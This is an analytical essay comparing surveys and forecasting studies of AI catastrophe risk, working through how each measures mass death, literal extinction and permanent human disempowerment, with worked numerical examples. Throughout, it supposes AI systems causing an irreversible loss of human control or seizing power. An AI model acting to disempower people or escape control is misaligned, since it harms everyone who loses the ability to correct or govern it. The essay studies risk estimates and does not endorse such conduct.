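| Event caused by AI | AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity killed | slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| More than 10% of humanity killed | rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | not specified | — | 62% | — |

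Experts thought the smaller event was at least twelve times as likely as the catastrophe by 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly. The published results add a less severe event to the tournament's scale, but they include no probability for extinction, so they can't update the tournament's ratio between catastrophe and extinction. They also don't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because the tournament's 12% did not depend on a particular rate of progress and came from different people.

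Superforecasters gave the smaller event a probability of 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. In the tournament, their probability of extinction had been about an eighth of the AI experts'. Superforecasters' probabilities therefore appear to fall more steeply than the experts' as the harm gets larger, and superforecasters don't seem less worried about AI in general. The comparison is rough because the two projects had different participants and their forecasts cover different periods.

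Among smaller events, participants most often described cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by accidents or attacks involving military systems. Some expected governments to respond to such events by imposing safeguards before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a disaster that kills 50 people could make a much larger one less likely, even though both would be evidence that AI is dangerous.

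The institute calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk for each respondent and then took the median of those shares, which is a better method than dividing one median by another. The median share was about 67% with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress. The same calculation for extinction and catastrophe would show how a typical forecaster divides AI risk between them.

### The Delphi study's five levels of harm

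Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland asked their 272 experts how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years. For each of 24 risks, such as cyberattacks or false information, the experts who knew the subject divided 100 percentage points among the five levels. They first answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in two later rounds after seeing other experts' answers and reasons.

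*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines each level for ten kinds of harm. The table shows three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 | at most minor violations |
| Minor | more serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | systematic voter suppression |
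| Severe | up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if AI companies and governments carry on as they do now. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0% and the centralization of power at 18.0%. With what the researchers called "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the first two figures fell to about 12% and the third to 11%. Even then, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

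The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) counts an outcome as catastrophic if it meets any one of several criteria, so the outcome need not involve mass deaths, as the title might suggest. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output, would count even if nobody died. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from false information at 12.8%, and some probably had in mind civil conflict or the collapse of public trust, which also count as catastrophic.

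Even counting only deaths, the top level includes both a disaster that kills two million people and one that kills all eight billion. Its definition also mentions an "existential threat to humanity," but as an alternative to a million deaths, so the phrase doesn't separate extinction from smaller disasters. An expert who gave the top level 20% might have put 19 of those percentage points on disasters with a few million deaths, or might have been thinking mostly of human extinction.

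Authoritarian lock-in raises a similar problem. It is the closest outcome in the table to the irreversible loss of control in ESPAI's direct question, but it is placed at the same level as financial losses from which the world could recover within a few years. The researchers acknowledge that lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths rather than one million, and note that another Delphi study could be used to agree on a better scale.

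#### Why the probabilities are so much higher than the tournament's

In the tournament, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.35% for experts. The Delphi study's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the experts' figure. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since the tournament's definition required 800 times as many deaths and did not count financial or political harm.

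The Delphi study and the tournament also differed in their participants, calculations and timing. The Delphi researchers point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried. They add that each expert rated only risks in their own field, which might worry them even more. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. The Delphi study's published probabilities are means, while the tournament's are medians. AI had also advanced for three more years by the time the Delphi study began.

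Adding up the 24 probabilities would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, the chance that at least one did so would be about 85%, but only if the risks were independent. The researchers did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it from the separate figures.

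### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field behind language models. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

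The 36% is the share of researchers who agreed with the statement, not the probability they gave to a catastrophe. The statement describes the catastrophe only as "plausible", which is as hard to convert to a probability as the "substantial" risk in Michie's 1970s poll. Groups with very different average probabilities could produce the same survey result. If those who agreed all saw a 1% chance and everyone else saw none, the average would be 0.36%. If those who agreed saw a 50% chance and the others 5%, the average would be about 21%.

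The answer options add to the difficulty because none was neutral, and the instructions told people to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" if they leaned even slightly to one side. Someone who weakly agreed may have been unsure whether the catastrophe was plausible, rather than sure that its probability was low.

All-out nuclear war is also a vague threshold. Some people imagine hundreds of millions of deaths, while others imagine a nuclear winter that kills most of humanity. Forecasters tend to think humanity would survive it. In the tournament, superforecasters put the chance that nuclear war would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. But "at least as bad" has no upper limit, so respondents would agree with the statement whether they were thinking of extinction or of a disaster with billions of survivors.

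Some respondents objected that nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates the share who are seriously concerned about harm from AI. That conclusion is reasonable for harm in general, but it doesn't mean that more than 36% expect harm on the scale of nuclear war. Other respondents objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose how to build and use them. They may have disagreed with the statement for that reason, even if they thought people could cause such a catastrophe by using AI.

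The sample is another limitation. The published results cover 327 people, about 5% of the researchers the survey targeted. The United States was overrepresented, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter.

### A small poll from October 2026

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. These answers have the same weakness as the NLP researchers' answers.

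Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten respondents also gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, but it doesn't define "catastrophe". Even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random, a result of about 40% would have a margin of error of more than nine points. The poll suggests that serious concern is still common among people who publish on AI, but it doesn't show whether they think anyone would survive such a catastrophe.

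### What each study can separate

Of these studies, only the tournament gives separate probabilities for AI killing a large part of humanity and for AI causing extinction. None gives a separate probability for a permanent loss of control that people survive.

| Study | Period | Threshold | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | to 2030, 2050 and 2100 | over 10% of humanity killed; fewer than 5,000 survivors | mass death with many survivors from near-total extinction |
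| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, ninth wave, 2026 | to 2050 for the smaller event; to 2030, 2050 and 2100 for the larger | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage; over 10% of humanity killed | smaller disasters from mass death, but not mass death from extinction |
| Delphi study, 2025 | to 2030 | five levels, the highest starting at over 1 million deaths, $100 billion or equivalent harm | lesser harms from the top level, but not a million deaths from extinction |
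| NLP researchers' survey, 2022 | this century | at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | people who find such a catastrophe plausible from those who don't |
| Cybernews poll, 2026 | this century | "catastrophe", with no reported definition | people who give it at least 10% from those who give it less |

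## What the answers imply about survivable and irreversible harm

Unlike the tournament's participants, ESPAI's respondents did not give separate estimates for mass death and extinction, so their answers set only wide limits on how they divide AI harm by severity.

### Limits on literal extinction

An answer to the direct question is the sum of two probabilities:

direct answer = probability of literal extinction + probability of disempowerment without extinction

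If people first lost control and later all died, the outcome would count as extinction, so the two terms don't overlap. Two invented respondents, Anna and Ben, both answer 10%:

| | Literal extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Ben | 1% | 9% | 10% |

Anna thinks that if AI does permanent damage, it will almost certainly kill everyone, while Ben expects humanity to survive in nine out of ten such cases. ESPAI records the same answer for both of them.

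Without further data, someone who answers 10% could put anything from 0% to 10% on literal extinction. Likewise, for the general wording in 2023, respondents' mean probability of literal extinction was between 0% and 16.2%, and their median between 0% and 5%. In 2024 the upper limits were 18.3% and 10%. The published numbers don't justify a lower limit above zero, though hardly anyone would believe zero. Grace takes the written comments as a sign that extinction's share of these probabilities is low, but the comments don't include a figure either.

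The five-category question may lower the upper limit. It gives human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents should put all of their probability of extinction in that category, which had a mean of 9% in 2023. If respondents also think that AI is no more likely to kill everyone without HLMI than with it, their mean probability of literal extinction can't be above 9%. This limit assumes that the five-category answers can be taken at face value, even though they fit poorly with the answers to the direct question.

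The same logic gives a stricter limit when applied to individuals. Someone who answered 30% to the direct question and gave the worst category 5% can have put at most 5% on extinction. For someone who answered 2% and 20%, the limit is 2%. Each person's limit is the lower of her two answers, so the average of these limits is probably below 9%. Anyone could calculate that average from the public 2023 data.

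### The worst category's share of bad outcomes

The five-category question also shows how respondents divide bad outcomes between "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, gives the results for all five categories:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Total |
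|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 9% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 75% |

On average, respondents gave the two bad categories a combined probability of 27% (18% + 9%), and the worst category made up a third of that. They gave good outcomes 52%, and the best category made up 44% of that (23 ÷ 52). Respondents therefore thought a good outcome was more likely to be extremely good than a bad outcome was to be extremely bad.

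The worst category's share of the probability given to bad outcomes was probably higher in 2022, when its mean was 14%. If the mean for "on balance bad" was also 18% that year, the share was 14 ÷ 32, or 44%. The share would have been as low as a third only if the mean for "on balance bad" had been 28%. That is unlikely, because Grace and colleagues found that respondents put less probability on the two extremes and more on the middle categories in 2023 than in 2022. They give only medians for 2016, and Portfolio omits this question from its account of 2024, so the calculation covers only two of the four waves.

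In Müller and Bostrom's older survey, people recruited through conferences put about 61% of the probability they gave to bad outcomes in the worst category. The Greek researchers and the most-cited authors, who are more like ESPAI's respondents, put about 35% there. That is close to ESPAI's 33% a decade later, even though ESPAI described the worst category as "e.g. human extinction" rather than "existential catastrophe". Only 55 people were in those two groups, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

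#### Why medians give the wrong share

The five medians for 2023 add up to only 75%, so they don't show how 100% is divided among the outcomes. Using them anyway gives the worst category 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, of the probability of a bad outcome. But groups with the same two medians can have very different shares, as two invented groups of three respondents show. Each cell gives a respondent's probability for "on balance bad", then for "extremely bad".

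| | First respondent | Second respondent | Third respondent | Medians | Share from the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30%, 1% | 10%, 5% | 15%, 60% | 15%, 5% | 55% |
| Group 2 | 40%, 0% | 15%, 5% | 10%, 6% | 15%, 5% | 14% |

Both groups have the same medians as ESPAI, 15% and 5%. In the first group, one very worried respondent puts most of her probability in the worst category, but this doesn't change the medians.

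The share based on means also has a weakness, because it gives more weight to respondents who expect bad outcomes. Someone who gives bad outcomes an 80% chance influences the result eight times as much as someone who gives them 10%. The median of respondents' individual shares would describe the typical researcher better, and it can be calculated from the 2023 data.

### Disasters that the net outcome hides

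Respondents weigh all the harm against all the benefit and report the net result, so the one-third share doesn't imply that two thirds of the bad futures they expect are disasters humanity survives.

Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster that kills 100 million people, followed by recovery and lasting prosperity, may answer "on balance good". The disaster then doesn't show up in either of the bad categories, or in her answer to the direct question, because the harm isn't permanent.

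Even if the first respondent considers her disaster 90% likely, a second respondent who considers it impossible, and expects no other disaster, might answer both questions the same way as the first. ESPAI's answers therefore put no useful limit on the probability of a survivable disaster. The five-category question also leaves out disasters caused by weaker AI before HLMI exists, unless respondents stretch "the overall impact of this" to include them.

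Researchers may well consider such disasters likely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the top level of harm starts at one million deaths, and experts gave most of the risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. A disaster that killed 100 million people would far exceed that threshold but fall well short of the roughly 800 million deaths that counted as a catastrophe in the tournament.

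A future can also be bad without containing a disaster, which is another reason "on balance bad" is a poor substitute for "survivable disaster". The table shows which category some possible futures would probably fall into.

| Future | Five-category question | Direct question | Survivable disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million die, then humanity recovers and prospers | on balance good | not included | yes |
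| 100 million die, and life stays somewhat worse after recovery | on balance bad | not included | yes |
| No disaster, but most people find life emptier without work | on balance bad | not included | no |
| Machines rule permanently and treat people well | could be good or bad | depends on the reading of "severe" | no |
| Civilization collapses and survivors can never rebuild | extremely bad | probably included | no |
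| Everyone dies | extremely bad | included | no |

The permanent collapse in the fifth row complicates even the division between extinction and disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, treats recoverable catastrophe, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction as four separate endpoints. In an irreversible collapse, the survivors lose the ability to shape their future, but nobody has taken control from them. An ESPAI respondent could reasonably count this as disempowerment, as the definition used here does, or decide that the word implies somebody or something else is in charge.

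### Applying the tournament's ratio

In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for catastrophe. The same ratio may not hold for ESPAI, but if it did, the 2023 median of 5% would imply a 1.25% chance of literal extinction, and the mean of 16.2% would imply about 4%.

The calculation fails because the two studies took their totals over different outcomes.

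| Outcome | Tournament's catastrophe | ESPAI's direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone dies | included | included |
| Over 10% die, and survivors permanently lose control | included | included |
| Over 10% die, and survivors recover | included | not included |
| Few die, but people permanently lose control | not included | included |

Two hypothetical forecasters could both match the AI experts' medians, 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe, and still give very different answers to ESPAI's direct question. The first thinks humanity would recover from any catastrophe short of extinction and sees no chance of losing control without mass death, so she would answer 3%, all of it extinction. The second thinks the survivors of such a catastrophe would never regain control, which adds 9%, and he sees an 18% chance that people lose control without mass death. He would answer 3% + 9%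 + 18% = 30%, of which extinction is a tenth. For both forecasters, the tournament's ratio of extinction to catastrophe is 25%.

The last row of the table is the hardest to deal with because the tournament has no figure for it. People could lose control permanently without any acute disaster, which is also why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* puts gradual disempowerment on a separate branch of its probability model.

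The definitions of extinction also differ. The tournament's allowed up to 4,999 survivors, while most ESPAI respondents probably took the word to mean no survivors. This should make only a small difference, unless respondents think AI would often leave a few thousand survivors.

The tournament's questions ran only to 2100, but this matters less, because adding a hundred-year limit lowered ESPAI's mean by only about two points.

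Differences between the respondents are a bigger obstacle. The tournament's experts, many of whom had ties to effective altruism, could disagree with ESPAI's much broader group of published researchers about both severity and the overall level of risk.

The tournament's ratio of extinction to catastrophe is imprecise even for its own participants. According to Grace and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median probability of extinction runs from 0.49% to 10%. If their median for catastrophe is held at 12%, the ratio could be anywhere from 4% to 83%. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the same people answered both questions and their two medians would tend to move together. But a ratio this uncertain would be of little use for ESPAI even if the definitions matched.

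Comparing the levels directly works no better than using the ratio, because the result depends almost entirely on whose extinction estimate one uses. The AI experts' 3% is 60% of ESPAI's 5% median, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 8% of it.

### Attempts to divide the answers

No published study appears to have divided the answers to ESPAI's direct question into extinction and disempowerment. Better statistical methods couldn't recover the split, because respondents never gave it. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts announced, deals with when AI will reach various milestones. It examines how to turn each respondent's dates and probabilities into a curve, and how to combine the curves into one forecast.

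Researchers who reused the question in 2026 kept its two outcomes together. Kauk introduces his study with the debate over whether AI could cause human extinction, then asks language models the combined question. He compares their answers by release date, price, developer region and level of reasoning, but none of these comparisons separates the outcomes. The survey at Harvard also asked about extinction and severe disempowerment together, so its 50.5% mean, like ESPAI's 16.2%, is hard to split between the two.

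The Forecasting Research Institute has made some progress on forecasting the political side of losing control. Its panel of experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. The forecast uses an existing index of democracy to classify countries, so forecasters know what they are predicting and can later check the result. But countries can return to democracy, and the forecast does not address whether these changes would lead to a permanent loss of control.

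Individual researchers sometimes say which outcome they mean. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He wrote that AI "could kill all humans", so his figure is for literal extinction. If he took ESPAI, his answer to the general wording would also have to be above 10%, plus whatever chance he gives to disempowerment. He is one person whose job is to prevent this kind of failure, so his view can't be treated as the field's.

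Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, warned in the same week of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". People could survive that, depending on what the AI systems did next. But the article that quotes him has only extinction in its headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Press coverage can also mix up extinction and survivable catastrophe. Insider.gr published a Greek version of a Bloomberg article and asked in the headline whether AI will kill us all. To answer the question, it cited the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, an event that up to 90% of humanity could survive.

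### When the split matters

Grace considers the distinction unimportant for many purposes. That is true for the purpose she emphasizes most, testing the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, because Anna and Ben are both evidence against that assumption. The distinction also matters little to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, since extinction and permanent disempowerment would both end human control over that future.

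It matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. With a world population of eight billion, Anna's 9% chance of extinction amounts to 720 million expected deaths, compared with 80 million for Ben's 1%. Ben's other 9% might involve many deaths or none, and readers can't tell which from his answer.

The choice of precautions also depends on which outcome a person fears. A well-stocked refuge for several thousand people might keep humanity going after a disaster that killed everyone else, so Anna would have some reason to build one. It would do almost nothing about the outcomes Ben fears, in which most people are alive but have no say over what happens to them.

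#### Whether a failure leaves a second chance

People usually make technologies safer by learning from accidents, which requires surviving them with the ability to change course. Neither extinction nor disempowerment would allow that, so separating them is not useful for this purpose, and Grace's decision to combine them is an advantage. However, ESPAI does not give a probability for survivable disasters to compare with the combined figure.

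Suppose two researchers both answer 10% to the direct question. One also sees a 40% chance of a serious AI disaster from which humanity recovers, while the other puts that chance at only 1%, a difference their ESPAI answers would not show. Irreversible disasters would then make up 20% of all serious disasters (10 out of 50) for the first researcher and 91% (10 out of 11) for the second. The first could reasonably put a lot of effort into reporting accidents and tightening the rules after each one. The second would want developers to prove that a system is safe before they build it, since she expects almost no warning from smaller failures.

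Extinction is permanent but disempowerment might not be, so the distinction matters when people are unsure whether a harm can be reversed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that a claim of permanence needs more evidence than a claim of severe harm, because similar losses can be temporary in one setting and permanent in another.

Ben's 9% for disempowerment, for example, could come from an 18% chance that people lose control and a 50% chance that, if they do, they never get it back. If new evidence convinced him that people would have a 90% chance of regaining control, his 9% would fall to 1.8%, and his answer to the direct question would fall from 10% to 2.8%. If Anna reasoned the same way about her 1%, the same evidence would lower her answer only from 10% to 9.2%.
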